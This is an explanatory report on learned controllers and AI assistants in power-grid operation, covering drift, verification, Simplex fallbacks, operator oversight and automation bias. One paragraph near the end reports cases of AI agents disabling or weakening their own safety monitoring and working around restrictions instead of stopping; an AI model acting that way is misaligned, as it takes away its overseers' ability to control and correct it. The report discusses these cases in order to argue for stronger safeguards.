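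Drift is a slower problem. A network learns how a grid behaved during one period, and then new power stations, batteries and data centres change the grid. The grid operator ERCOT warns that engineers must keep retuning their models for this reason, though it does not describe an accident that drift caused. Staff can detect drift in a forecast by comparing the forecast with what happened. Drift is harder to detect in a controller, because nobody sees what the grid would have done if the controller had acted differently.

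Incorrect inputs cause trouble for any controller, as the loose sensors did at Taum Sauk. In simulations, small measurement errors can make a reinforcement-learning agent choose badly. In ERCOT's real-time market, which used conventional software, most pricing anomalies came from incorrect inputs to the dispatch program, and some problems could go undetected for more than six months. Engineers can work out which inputs matter most from a written rule, but with a network they have to find out by testing.

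One precaution is to give the agent fewer inputs. In Zetto and colleagues' tests, an agent that received only the load on each line did slightly better than one that received all the available data. An agent running a real grid would probably need more than the line loads, but each unnecessary measurement is another one that can be wrong.

Several learned controllers could also interfere with one another. Suppose a region is short of 300 MW and the electricity price rises. Fifty battery owners have each trained a controller on prices from a time when there were few batteries, and each controller has learned to discharge 20 MW when the price is high. Together they supply 1,000 MW, which turns the shortage into a surplus of 700 MW. The price falls, all the batteries stop, and the shortage returns. Each controller would have worked well alone, like the voltage devices that are stable alone but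 not in a group.

Fixed rules could produce the same swings, but learning makes them harder to predict. Owners who never shared their settings may still end up with similar controllers, because they trained them on the same prices. Retraining one controller also changes the conditions for all the others. The controllers might learn to act at different times or keep overreacting to one another.

This example is invented. In the closest real case, Spanish power plants' output jumped in response to prices on the morning of the 2025 blackout, but no learned controllers are known to have been involved. Spain had no general limit on how fast plants could change their output. Such a limit would also slow a group of learned controllers, and a grid operator could enforce it without knowing how any of them worked.

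## Ways to make a learned controller readable, proven or bounded

Engineers can replace a learned controller's neural network with a model people can read, prove that the network's output will stay within set limits, or limit what the controller can do. Researchers have tried all three approaches on simulated power systems, and Google has used limits and a fallback in its data centres.

### Reading the model itself

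Many researchers keep the network and add an explanation afterwards. Nejati Amiri, Annaz and colleagues trained a network to run a simulated microgrid (a small local grid with its own generation) during a cyclone in India (*Deep Reinforcement Learning with Local Interpretability for Transparent Microgrid Resilience Energy Management*, 2025). They explained its decisions with LIME, a program that changes the inputs slightly, records how the output changes and fits a simple formula to the results. For one decision to charge the battery, the formula gave the most weight to the battery's charge level.

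Cynthia Rudin argues against this practice in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018). The formula is a second model, and if it matched the network everywhere, nobody would need the network. An explanation that agrees with the network 90% of the time is wrong the other 10%, and the user cannot tell when.

An explanation can also predict a model's output correctly but give the wrong reason for it. Journalists at ProPublica built a simple model of COMPAS, a commercial program that American courts use to predict reoffending. Their model used race, and they concluded that COMPAS did too. Rudin thinks COMPAS may not depend on race, except through race's correlations with age and criminal history. In a control room, an explanation might similarly cite high demand when the neural network had responded to the time of day.

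Rudin would use a model that people can read from the start, such as a short list of if-then rules. Rudin says such a model is often no less accurate when the data consist of well-organised, meaningful quantities. In a project to predict failures in New York City's grid, which had cable records going back to the 1890s, the algorithms differed by at most 1% on a fixed set of data. Being able to read the models helped the team find errors in the data, and correcting these improved the predictions significantly.

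The best objection is that predicting failures is easier than running a grid. Nejati Amiri and colleagues say that readable controllers often perform worse, so they prefer to explain a neural network afterwards. Rule-based programs came second in RTE's competitions, which is evidence against that claim, although they also used a simulator to test their actions. Nobody has shown that a short list of rules could run a large grid well.

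Explanations added afterwards are still useful for testing. In *Trustworthy and Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Energy-Efficient Process Control*, Bezold, Wagner and colleagues (2025) fed extreme, hand-picked inputs to a network that controlled industrial air compressors and checked whether its responses made physical sense. The network used about 4% less energy than the installed controller, but the researchers wanted more work on rare conditions before anyone used such a controller where safety depends on it.

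### Copying a network into a decision tree

Engineers can also let a network learn the task and then copy its behaviour into a readable model. Dmitruka and Freivalds (2026), in *Interpretable Policy Distillation for Power Grid Topology Control*, did this to control switching in a simulated grid with 14 substations. They trained a network by reinforcement learning, then recorded its actions whenever a line was above 85% of its limit. An ordinary learning program then built a decision tree, a branching series of yes-or-no tests, to predict those actions.

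The tree had 199 nodes, including 100 endpoints that each specified an action, and no decision needed more than 18 tests. Its action matched the network's top-ranked action 78.3% of the time and was among the network's top three 99.9% of the time. Dmitruka and Freivalds then ran the tree and the network on 100 new simulations of up to three weeks.

| Controller | Average five-minute steps survived (maximum 6,048) | Full runs completed (of 100) |
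|---|---|---|
| Doing nothing | 1,584 | 3 |
| Neural network | 3,884 | 37 |
| Decision tree copied from it | 4,728 | 59 |

The tree's average reward was 23% higher than the network's, so copying lost no performance. It helps explain this result that the network was only partly trained and chose its actions partly at random, whereas the tree always took the same action in the same situation. The tree survived 78% of the available time on average, while Zetto and colleagues' best tree-search agent survived 98% of a four-week test on a grid of the same size. The study shows that a tree can replace a mediocre network, but not yet that it can replace a very good one.

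The tree also does not explain the network, because the network relied mainly on how heavily the lines were loaded and the tree mainly on which busbar each piece of equipment was connected to. Reading the tree is useful only if the tree itself controls the grid. In one run the tree briefly pushed a line above 120% of its limit, and Dmitruka and Freivalds say a real installation would need separate safety checks and a fallback.

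An engineer could read all 199 nodes in an afternoon and remove a bad branch. An operator with a few seconds could not follow 18 tests in a row, so the tree might still be too hard to follow in the control room. Grid size could also be a problem, since real grids have far more than 14 substations. A group of 100 trees, with 190,628 nodes in total, performed almost exactly as well as the single tree but is far too large to read.

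### Proving limits on a network's output

Testing a network on a million inputs does not rule out a bad answer somewhere between them. A proof can, because it covers every input in a range at once. Take a network with a single unit:

output = 0.5 × max(0, 2 × x1 − x2)

The max(0, …) part turns negative numbers into zero and leaves others alone. Many networks consist of large numbers of units like this. Suppose x1 is always between 0.8 and 1.0, and x2 between 0.2 and 0.5. The expression inside the brackets is smallest when x1 is low and x2 is high:

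2 × 0.8 − 0.5 = 1.1

and largest in the opposite case:

2 × 1.0 − 0.2 = 1.8

Both numbers are positive, so max(0, …) does not change them, and halving them puts the output between 0.55 and 0.90. No input in the range can push the output above a limit of 1.0.

In a larger network, this arithmetic gives ranges that are too wide. Suppose two units both compute max(0, x), with x between 0 and 1, and the output is the first unit's value minus the second's. The output is always zero, but a program that treats the two units separately gets a range from −1 to 1. Splitting the range of x in half and checking each half narrows the result to between −0.5 and 0.5. More splitting narrows the range further but takes longer.

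An exact method accounts for whether each unit is on (passing its number along) or off (giving zero). A network with 750 units has 2⁷⁵⁰ on-off patterns, a number with 226 digits. Solvers can rule out most of these patterns without checking each one, but they can still fail on large networks.

Spyros Chatzivasileiadis and colleagues at the Technical University of Denmark have led much of this work on power systems. Venzke and Chatzivasileiadis (2019), in *Verification of Neural Network Behaviour*, checked networks that classify a grid's condition as safe or unsafe, on grids of up to 162 buses, the points where lines, generators and customers connect. Venzke, Qu and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Optimal Power Flow*, then studied networks that choose the cheapest output for each generator, on grids of up to 300 buses. The worst violations of generator and line limits were up to ten times larger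 than tests on sample data had shown. They occurred at the edges of the input range. Training the network on a wider range than it would face in use made them smaller.

In *Neural Networks for AC Optimal Power Flow* (2025), Giraud, Nellikkath and colleagues extended this to the full alternating-current problem, which includes voltage and reactive power. Their largest network had three layers of 250 units and predicted the voltages on a 793-bus grid about 60,000 times faster than a conventional program calculated them. They trained one version normally and another with a penalty for the worst violation that a quick bounding calculation could not rule out.

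| Voltage beyond its limit on the 793-bus grid, as a multiple of nominal voltage | Ordinary training | Training with the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Worst case in 5,000 tests | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| Proven upper bound for all inputs | 53.0 | 0.35 |

Testing alone would have favoured the ordinary network. Its real worst case is probably far below 53, because the bounding method is loose and the researchers stopped each calculation after five minutes. The other network's true worst case is between 0.05 and 0.35. Giraud and colleagues write that 0.35 might still be too high for wide use. That understates the problem, because Spain's grid collapsed at voltages not much more than 10% above nominal. The penalty also reduced the network's match with active demand at individual buses from 89.5% to 84.9%.

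On the 57-bus grid, researchers proved that the specially trained neural network would not overload any line at any demand between 60 and 100% of the nominal level. On a grid of 793 buses, which is large enough to be of practical interest, they can only bound a neural network's errors and have not shown that it is safe.

The proving software can be wrong too. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) compared 13 tools on tasks that included a power-flow problem. Eight tools gave at least one answer that the organisers counted as incorrect or that lacked the required counterexample. The winner, α,β-CROWN, which Giraud and colleagues also used, solved 3,164 tasks and gave one such answer. It also failed to finish about 5% of 60,000 image-recognition checks within 1,000 seconds each. Ladner and colleagues still call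 neural network verification an open problem.

### What a proof leaves out

The proof for the tiny network does not cover whether the inputs are accurate. If x1 is really 1.2 but a faulty sensor reads 0.9, the output stays below 0.90 as proven, but the network is responding to a condition that does not exist. At Taum Sauk, a proof about the pump controller would have held even as water poured over the wall. If the sensor correctly reads 1.2, the input is outside the proven range and the output can reach 1.1, which is above the limit.

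A proof about a grid also depends on a model of that grid. Venzke and colleagues assumed that the layout of lines stayed fixed, so their result would not cover a day when a line was out of service. Some physical models are too complex to use in a worst-case proof, such as the model of a North Sea wind power hub in *Closing the Loop* (2022), though it could help train a neural network. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, show how to check a network together with the system it controls, for example to prove that the combined system is stable. They note that many earlier methods worked poorly on larger systems.

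A proof covers other controllers only if someone includes them. Three voltage devices that each remove 80% of an error could all pass when checked alone, but would still drive the voltage back and forth when installed together.

The strongest objection is that engineers can prove only that a controller stays within the limits they have thought to write down. A network that gave 0.6 for every input would satisfy the limit of 1.0 but be useless. STPA can help engineers choose which limits to check, but no proof can show that the list is complete.

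### A simple controller that can take over

The Simplex design allows for a main controller that nobody fully understands. *S3A* (2012) describes the idea as "using simplicity to control complexity". A complex controller normally runs the plant. When danger is near, a decision module switches to a simpler controller that engineers trust. The complex controller can be a network of any size, because the safety argument does not depend on that controller.

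Engineers disagree about how much they must prove about a backup controller. According to *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021), one school wants to verify the backup, the monitor and the switching logic thoroughly, while another makes no assumptions about the backup. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) uses checks during operation instead of a proof in advance, so even the backup can be a neural network. For a power plant, a simple backup seems better where one exists, since operators may have to work with it in an emergency.

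*Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) describes a system from Google and its AI company DeepMind that at first only recommended cooling settings for Google's data centres. Operators found the recommendations took too much effort to carry out, so the companies let the system act directly. Swissgrid later automated its own program after a similar experience.

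Every five minutes, the system collects readings from thousands of sensors, and neural networks predict how possible actions would affect energy use. The system discards actions in which it has low confidence and checks the rest against limits set by the operators. It sends the best one to the data centre, where the local control system checks it against separate limits. If the AI system breaks a limit, control passes automatically to a neutral state. Operators can also switch off the AI system at any time, and conventional rules then take over smoothly.

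Savings in cooling energy grew from 12% at launch to about 30% after nine months. Google kept the system within a narrower operating range than it could have used, giving up some savings for safety. These are the companies' own figures, and they don't include how often the fallback took over. Cooling suits this design because a five-minute cycle is fast enough, whereas a grid can lose its balance in seconds and has no neutral state in which it can wait.

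### Knowing when to switch

The decision module must act while the backup can still prevent harm. Suppose voltage must stay below 420 kV and the backup needs ten seconds to stop a rise. If voltage can rise by 0.5 kV per second, roughly the pace in parts of Spain before the blackout, the latest safe moment to switch is at

420 − 0.5 × 10 = 415 kV

If the voltage can rise by 2 kV per second, the backup must take over at 400 kV, which is the grid's normal voltage. The learned controller would then hardly ever be in control. The main objection to Simplex is that when the worst case develops quickly, a safe switching rule can remove most of the benefit of the complex controller.

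Damare, Roy and colleagues (2022), in *A Barrier Certificate-based Simplex Architecture with Application to Microgrids*, calculated a switching rule for a solar inverter in a simulated microgrid. The main controller was a neural network and the backup was a conventional droop controller, which adjusts voltage in proportion to reactive power. They constructed a function h that is negative in every unsafe condition and that cannot fall from positive to negative while the backup is in charge. Every 3.2 milliseconds, the decision module predicts h one step ahead and switches if

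predicted h − largest possible prediction error ≤ 0

It also switches if the system might leave the range of conditions for which the error estimate holds.

To test the rule, Damare and colleagues used a deliberately bad controller that kept raising the voltage. Over 100 runs, the switch to the backup came after 127.4 steps on average, and the voltage would have passed its limit after 130.2. The rule therefore let the main controller run for almost all the time available before the limit. In ordinary runs, the neural network never triggered the switch and reached the target voltage in about two-thirds of the time the backup needed.

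The margin of 2.8 steps is only nine milliseconds, so it depends on prompt measurements and an accurate model. In this experiment, the mathematical model matched the detailed simulator to within about 0.2% of the voltage. A real grid changes as lines and plants go in and out of service, so a model that was accurate last month may not be accurate today. If the decision module uses the same faulty sensor as the network, it will not switch at all.

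If the network regains control as soon as the danger passes, it may cause the same problem again, and control could switch back and forth many times a second. Damare and colleagues wait until the system seems likely to stay safe for several steps before returning control to the network. This estimate can be wrong, but an error does not make the system unsafe, because the backup can take over again.

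### When many filters switch at once

Damare and colleagues protected one inverter, but a grid might have thousands, each with its own safety filter. Suppose 40 batteries each supply 20 MW under learned controllers, and each has a filter that stops its output when voltage looks abnormal. If a short circuit disturbs the voltage across the region, every filter will correctly stop its battery, and the grid will lose 800 MW at once. Relays on small generators in Britain and backup supplies in Virginia's data centres, which use fixed logic, have already caused similar losses.

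*A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (2017) gives each component a contract that sets out how it will behave, provided its neighbours behave as expected. Engineers can then work out each switching rule separately, without analysing every combination. But the guarantee fails if a neighbour breaks its contract or never had one, and a data centre with an undisclosed dip counter would be such a neighbour.

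A backup that reduced each battery's output steadily over 200 seconds would help more, because the grid would lose 4 MW per second and other plants would have time to replace the lost power. The batteries should also return gradually to avoid a second disturbance. Where equipment cannot safely ramp down that slowly, the grid operator has to treat all 800 MW as a single possible loss and keep enough reserve to cover it. To do that, the operator needs to know what triggers each filter and what the backup does next, even if nobody can explain the learned controller.

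## Whether operators can oversee what they cannot follow

Rules for AI in power systems mostly rely on a person to supervise it and overrule it when it is wrong. This protects the grid only if operators can tell good advice from bad in the time they have. Researchers have hardly tested whether grid operators can do this, so most of the evidence comes from nuclear simulators, aviation, medicine and online experiments with the public.

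### What rules and guidance ask

NERC's November 2024 white paper, *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning in Real-Time System Operations*, allows AI to advise operators but leaves the final say with them. Unlike NERC's reliability standards, the white paper is not binding.

Nine security agencies from seven countries gave more detailed advice in the American cybersecurity agency CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025). Operational technology means the computers that control physical equipment. The agencies advise companies to check first whether an established technology would do the job. They say a company that chooses AI should limit how much the AI directly controls equipment without a human in the loop, and keep a way to fall back on conventional automation or manual control. The agencies also write that language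 models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions".

CISA and its partners warn that when AI controls equipment directly, a problem can grow before operators notice it. The agencies encourage companies to try tools that explain an AI system's decisions, but say it is an open question whether these tools are good enough for industrial control. They also want companies to set thresholds at which control returns to a non-AI system, a safeguard that would work even if nobody understood the AI.

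The European Union's AI Act of 2024 makes human oversight a legal duty for high-risk AI systems, which include safety components in the supply of electricity. Article 14 requires developers to design these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, interpret their output, override it and stop the system. The overseers must also stay aware of their own tendency to rely on the system too much, which the Act calls automation bias. These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, to December 2027 at the latest for this type of system.

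The Act's preamble describes a "safety component" narrowly, as equipment that protects the infrastructure or people but that the infrastructure can function without. A program that selects the cheapest reserve power, as Swissgrid's does, may well fall outside that description, although its errors could still unbalance a grid.

In *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications* (2024), the British, Canadian and American nuclear regulators proposed a graded approach, in which the scrutiny an AI system receives depends on how much it can do on its own and how serious the consequences of its failure would be. By that reasoning, a program that searches maintenance records needs far less scrutiny than one that moves control rods. This is more practical than one rule for all AI, because a plant has few people qualified to supervise AI and can assign them to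 the systems that matter most.

### How long an operator has to check

Advice is useful only if the operator can check it and still act in time. Mussi, Metelli and colleagues, in *Human-AI Interaction in Safety-Critical Network Infrastructures*, call the latest moment for starting an action the "last time to decide":

last time to decide = deadline − time the action needs to take effect

Suppose an overloaded line will trip in 15 minutes and a power station needs nine minutes to reduce its output, so the operator must order the reduction within six minutes. If a program takes two minutes to produce a recommendation, four minutes remain for checking it. An operator who needs five minutes to run a separate simulation must either trust the program or miss the deadline.

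The California blackout of 2011 shows that the deadline for a decision can pass before a failure begins. Operators called on a power plant that needed 20 minutes to start, but San Diego separated from the northern grid less than 11 minutes after the first line tripped. For that plant to help, they would have had to call on it about nine minutes before the line tripped.

An assistant can give operators more time by warning them early. *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (Leyli-abadi, Bessa and colleagues) describes a proposal by Marot and others for an assistant that raises an alarm in advance when it has little confidence in its own next actions. The operator could then take over before the situation became urgent. This would help with problems that the assistant can recognise as difficult. But a neural network can be confident and wrong, especially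 in conditions outside its training data, and the assistant would then raise no early alarm.

### Tests with grid and nuclear operators

The Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL), a US government laboratory, has developed a way to test how operators use advice from a machine-learning tool. *A Methodology for Evaluating Operator Usage of Machine Learning Recommendations* (2022) describes PNNL's trial of ACAT, an early-stage neural network. When contingency analysis finds that losing a line or generator would overload other equipment, ACAT recommends how to prevent the overload.

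The participant solved simulated grid problems while wearing a chest harness that recorded heartbeats, because the time between beats tends to vary less when people are thinking hard. Since most grid problems have several good solutions, the researchers could not mark the answers right or wrong. They measured three other things:

- how long the participant took to put a plan into effect
- how many changes the plan made to the grid, and how large they were
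- how far any equipment remained outside its limits

After each trial, participants filled out a questionnaire on how reliable, competent and understandable ACAT seemed. The researchers note that the questionnaire measures perceived reliability, which may differ from how well the program works.

The trial had only one participant, so it demonstrates a method but cannot show how often operators catch a network's mistakes. To measure that, a study would need to give many operators a mix of good and bad recommendations under time pressure and compare their results with those of operators working alone.

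*Operator perspectives and attitudes to evolving tasks and tools* (Svensson, Borell and Osvalder, 2026) surveyed 15 grid operators in the Nordic countries. The operators said that a more volatile grid required more active balancing, and they regarded automation as essential. They also worried about its reliability, about stress and about the skills they would need. Some of their hesitation came from experience with outdated systems and with too many tools at once. Adding an AI adviser without removing an older tool could make that overload worse. The survey asked about attitudes, so it does not show how well operators would supervise a program.

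Small studies are partly unavoidable. The United States has only about 140 primary and backup transmission control centres (Choi, Jain and colleagues, 2024, *Generative AI for Power Grid Operations*), and someone has to cover the shift of every operator who takes part in an experiment.

Nuclear researchers have an advantage because they can test licensed operators in full-scale simulators. Laboratory research had suggested that more automation improves routine performance but makes people worse at handling its failures. Greg Jamieson and Gyrd Skraaning did not find that trade-off in the simulator tests they described in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (2020). They later reported that displays showing what the automatic equipment is doing can improve operators' performance.

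These results deserve weight because the participants were professionals in a realistic control room. But the automation was conventional, so a display could show its current step and what would come next, whereas a neural network has no such list of steps to display.

The European project AI4REALNET, which includes the French and Dutch grid companies RTE and TenneT, is working on AI assistants for power grids, railways and air traffic control. Leyli-abadi and colleagues set out a general design for these assistants. An assistant would predict problems, suggest actions and learn from the operator's choices, while a separate function monitored it for unusual behaviour. The operator would also learn from the assistant, for example by trying out alternatives or seeing patterns in past decisions. The paper illustrates the design with a power-grid case but does not test it with operators.

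When an operator and an assistant learn from each other, the assistant keeps changing and the operator's knowledge of its weaknesses goes out of date. Such a test should measure this effect. TenneT's fixed shortlist for GridOptions avoided the problem.

### Over-reliance and fading skill

Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick examined over-reliance in *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999). Students performed a simulated flight task, some with a very reliable but imperfect computer that monitored the instruments and recommended actions. Students who had the computer missed more events than those who worked without it, because they tended not to notice events it did not report. Some also followed its wrong recommendations, even though instruments they knew to be completely reliable showed otherwise.

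Trained operators should do better than students, but it is unclear by how much. Linda Onnasch, Christopher Wickens and colleagues pooled 18 experiments, mostly from laboratories, in *Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation* (2014). More automation generally improved routine performance and reduced workload, but people coped worse when it failed. This harm was most likely when the automation chose actions rather than only presenting information. The nuclear simulator results suggest the opposite, so the effect may depend on the job and on how well people know it.

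Very reliable advice gives operators little practice at finding mistakes, as Bainbridge's argument implies. Suppose a program gives 20 recommendations per shift and one in 1,000 is wrong. An operator will see a wrong one about once every 50 shifts. If the operator catches half of them, one still gets through about every 100 shifts, and the operator may go months without seeing a reason to doubt the program.

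Warnings about rare events cause the opposite problem. Suppose a program checks the grid every five minutes, and a serious overload is developing in one check out of 1,000. The program detects 99% of these overloads and gives a false alarm in 1% of the other checks. Over 100,000 checks, or nearly a year, it gives

99 correct alarms + 999 false alarms = 1,098 alarms

Only 9% of the alarms are correct, so an operator who has learned to ignore them is usually right. Cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.1% raises the share of correct alarms to about half. For this reason, CISA and its partners advise companies to compare false alarms with the number of real events. A supplier's advertised "99% accuracy" does not show the control room what share of alarms will be correct.

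Skill may also fade, though evidence suggests some skills last better than others. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), Stephen Casner and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator at different levels of automation. Most could still scan the instruments and fly by hand, even if they seldom practised. They had more trouble keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display, working out the next navigation step and recognising failed instruments. Grid operators' work is much more like this second group of tasks, so their skills may fade more than pilots' manual flying skills do.

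A medical study found that doctors may have lost skill within months of starting to use AI. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues studied colonoscopies done without AI at four Polish centres, before and after the centres introduced AI to help doctors find growths (*Endoscopist Deskilling Risk After Exposure to Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, 2025). Doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4% of these examinations before the introduction and in 22.4% afterwards. The study measured professionals doing their ordinary work, but it compared two periods and did not assign doctors at random, so other changes may explain part of the fall.

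A working group of CIGRÉ, the international association of grid engineers, studied machine learning in grid operation from 2022 to 2024 and warned that with less human oversight, people can end up understanding less about how AI's decisions affect the grid. CISA and its partners recommend training staff to check AI output against independent evidence, such as vibration, temperature and voltage readings or their own senses. At Taum Sauk, two employees discovered the high water by looking at it.

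### Explanations that persuade and explanations that help

Operators may not supervise an algorithm better when it explains itself. Gagan Bansal, Tongshuang Wu and colleagues tested a version of this idea in *Does the Whole Exceed Its Parts?* (2021). Online volunteers judged whether reviews were positive or negative and answered law-school admission questions, with help from an AI about as accurate as they were. The AI's advice improved their results, but adding explanations did not improve them further. Explanations made people more likely to accept the advice whether it was right or wrong.

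Operators can come to trust a program more without making better decisions. For example, suppose a program gives 100 recommendations, 80 good and 20 bad. The operator decides correctly by accepting a good recommendation or rejecting a bad one.

| | Good advice accepted (of 80) | Bad advice accepted (of 20) | Correct decisions (of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 64 | 8 | 76 |
| Persuasive explanation | 72 | 16 | 76 |
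| Explanation the operator can check | 72 | 4 | 88 |

With the persuasive explanation, operators accept 88 recommendations instead of 72, and a survey would probably find that they trusted the program more. But they make just as many mistakes as before, and the mistakes may be more dangerous because twice as many bad recommendations now reach the grid.

Explanations have helped in other experiments. Helena Vasconcelos, Matthew Jörke and colleagues ran five studies in which 731 online participants solved mazes with an AI's advice (*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, 2023). Participants relied less on wrong advice when the maze was hard and the explanation made the answer much easier to check, for example by marking the proposed route. People seem to weigh the effort of checking against its benefit.

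In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos tested ways to make people think before accepting an AI's advice. They asked 199 online participants to choose ingredients that would lower the carbohydrates in a meal. Some had to make their own choice before seeing the AI's, and others had to wait for its answer. These measures reduced over-reliance more than ordinary explanations did, but participants liked the most effective designs least. A company that chooses control-room software by asking operators which version they prefer could therefore choose one that does less to prevent over-reliance.

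None of these online participants ran a power grid, and an operator who understands the equipment may see through an explanation that would persuade a layperson. The maze result probably applies best to operators, because it depends on how hard the answer is to check. If an algorithm recommends splitting a substation, a list of the inputs that most influenced the recommendation would be hard to check. A forecast that line 1 will carry 110 MW after the split, supported by a simulation, would be easier. *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems* (Al-Refai, Shahbaz and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar distinction between stories that merely justify a result and explanations that people can test.

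Another approach is to give operators several options instead of a single recommendation. Leyli-abadi and colleagues describe GridOptions, which does this, as the first AI-based decision-support tool in a transmission control room, although its first version used search, not machine learning. It shows evidence for and against each option and leaves the choice to the operator, which should make it harder to accept advice without thinking. Comparing options takes longer, but GridOptions plans for the next day, so operators have time. During an emergency, an operator might prefer a single answer.

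### Language-model assistants

A large language model is a neural network trained on huge amounts of text. It can answer questions in ordinary language and write computer code, but it can also make false statements just as fluently. Choi and colleagues at the National Renewable Energy Laboratory (now the National Laboratory of the Rockies) developed eGridGPT to help operators interpret data and make decisions. They consider testing and human oversight essential because the system may give false answers.

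*Generative AI for Grid Operations* (Kroposki) describes eGridGPT, which combines a language model with a digital twin, a simulation of the real grid. The language model turns the operator's question into a task for the simulator, the simulator calculates the power flows, and the language model presents the result. The developers want it to study 1,000 outage scenarios in 30 minutes and to help operators with 1,000 alarms an hour. Few people could read an alarm every 3.6 seconds, let alone work out how the alarms are connected.

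The simulator is an important check. A language model asked directly for the load on a line may invent a number, while a power-flow program calculates it from the laws of physics. But the check covers only the calculation. Suppose an operator asks whether a line can go out of service at 14:00. The assistant removes the line from the simulation but uses the morning's demand, and correctly reports that a neighbouring line would run at 92% of its limit. By 14:00, the power on that line will be 20% higher:

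0.92 × 1.2 = 1.10

The line would be 10% over its limit, although the solver made no mistake. The grid model could also list a line as in service when it is out, as MISO's did in 2003, or the language model could misreport a correct result. An assistant should therefore show the time, the demand and the list of lines out of service beside every answer. An operator can check those in a few seconds.

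Choi and colleagues also suggest that generative AI could improve state estimation where measurements are missing. This might give operators a more complete view of the grid, but they would need to see which values came from instruments and which the AI had filled in. Otherwise they could mistake a plausible guess for a measurement and not notice that part of the grid is unmeasured.

Kroposki's slides show another tool, SEA-IT, which sorts alarms and proposes responses. In the example, the operator asks it to check the alarms and run simulations. SEA-IT then asks for a yes or no on each of three steps: restarting a failed data link, rerunning the power-flow calculation, and changing generator output. The first two mainly improve the operator's information, while the third changes the grid. An operator who has just approved two harmless steps could easily approve the third out of habit. A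 safer design would make the third step look different and show its predicted effect before asking for approval.

According to Kroposki, NERC's security rules do not currently allow cloud services for this work, so the laboratory wants a model that runs on a company's own computers, or even on a laptop. The rules probably keep the largest commercial models out of the control room.

In 2026 utilities mostly used AI for slower work. *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI* (Wilden, 2026) lists demand forecasting and deciding which equipment to maintain first. Utility Dive (2026) reports that Consolidated Edison, which supplies New York City, uses AI for customer service, inspections and mapping, and that the New York Power Authority uses it to find overgrown vegetation in drone images. Santee Cooper, a public utility in South Carolina, plans to let AI agents carry out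 multi-step processes on their own. It declined to say which ones, but its finance chief said people would remain responsible for accountability and risk management.

Regulators do not have complete information either. In September 2026, New York's Public Service Commission ordered utilities to list every use of AI in their operations and disclose their procedures for controlling it. The commission said the extent of AI use in the state's utilities "remains unclear". An inventory is a modest requirement, but a regulator needs to know that a system exists to judge whether people supervise it properly.

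One expert told Wilden that most utilities would be unable to work out afterwards which data an AI system had used, what it had done and why. This is one person's judgement, but the risk is real. Some Spanish plant owners had no recordings of their own disconnections in 2025, even though those involved ordinary relays. For an AI agent, a useful record would include the data it received, the model version, every program it called, the results and what the operator approved. CISA and its partners also recommend logging an AI's actions under its own identity, so that investigators can tell them apart from a person's.

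The company legally required to explain a decision may not hold the records needed to explain it. Piernot's *Who is responsible when the AI is wrong?* describes this problem in European law, with examples such as hiring and credit. A grid operator that buys an assistant could be in the same position if the supplier keeps the logs, so it should settle access to them in the contract.

Agents that carry out many steps are harder to supervise than assistants that answer one question, because an early error can affect everything that follows. If each step has a 99% chance of being right and errors are independent, a 20-step task is entirely right with a probability of

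0.99²⁰ ≈ 0.82

An operator who approved only the final result would have to find a mistake somewhere in the other 18% of tasks. Al-Refai and colleagues surveyed four fields, including power systems, and found that inadequate human oversight of agents was a recurring gap.

AI developers have also reported that their agents overstepped limits. OpenAI described two cases in which agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring, according to ABC News's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (October 2026). Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) reported that its model Claude had often worked around restrictions instead of stopping. A utility should therefore keep an agent's logs and off switch where the agent cannot change them.

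### Who should have the final say

Many engineers want to keep the operator in charge, as does NERC. PNNL's *An Electric Grid That Thinks Ahead* (2024) also favours AI with human expertise in the loop. ERCOT expects machine learning to give its operators faster recommendations at critical moments. An operator may know things that are not in the program's data, such as that a crew is working on a line or that a sensor has been unreliable all week. Making decisions also keeps operators in practice and leaves somebody accountable.

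Giving operators the final say may help while a program is mediocre but do harm once it is very good, at least in ordinary conditions. *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments from many fields. On average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two working alone. The combination tended to outperform both when people were better than the AI, but adding a person tended to make the result worse when the AI was better. The experiments are weaker evidence about rare emergencies, where a program that is usually better may suddenly be much worse.

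Operators can also be blamed unfairly. Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame for a system they could barely control, and gives Three Mile Island as an example. An operator who has one minute to approve a recommendation from a neural network they cannot interpret is in a similar position. The company can say that a human made the decision, even though the operator had little chance of making a different one.

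A second position is that the algorithm should be allowed to act within fixed limits. Swissgrid and Google both moved from advice to automatic control after operators found the advice too much work to use. Railways are considering a similar approach. Mussi and colleagues describe highly automated systems that reroute trains by themselves, while supervisors review the results and adjust priorities and delay thresholds. The supervisors oversee the program's general behaviour, which is more realistic than checking each decision. Grid operators already treat protection relays this way, letting them clear short circuits without approval.

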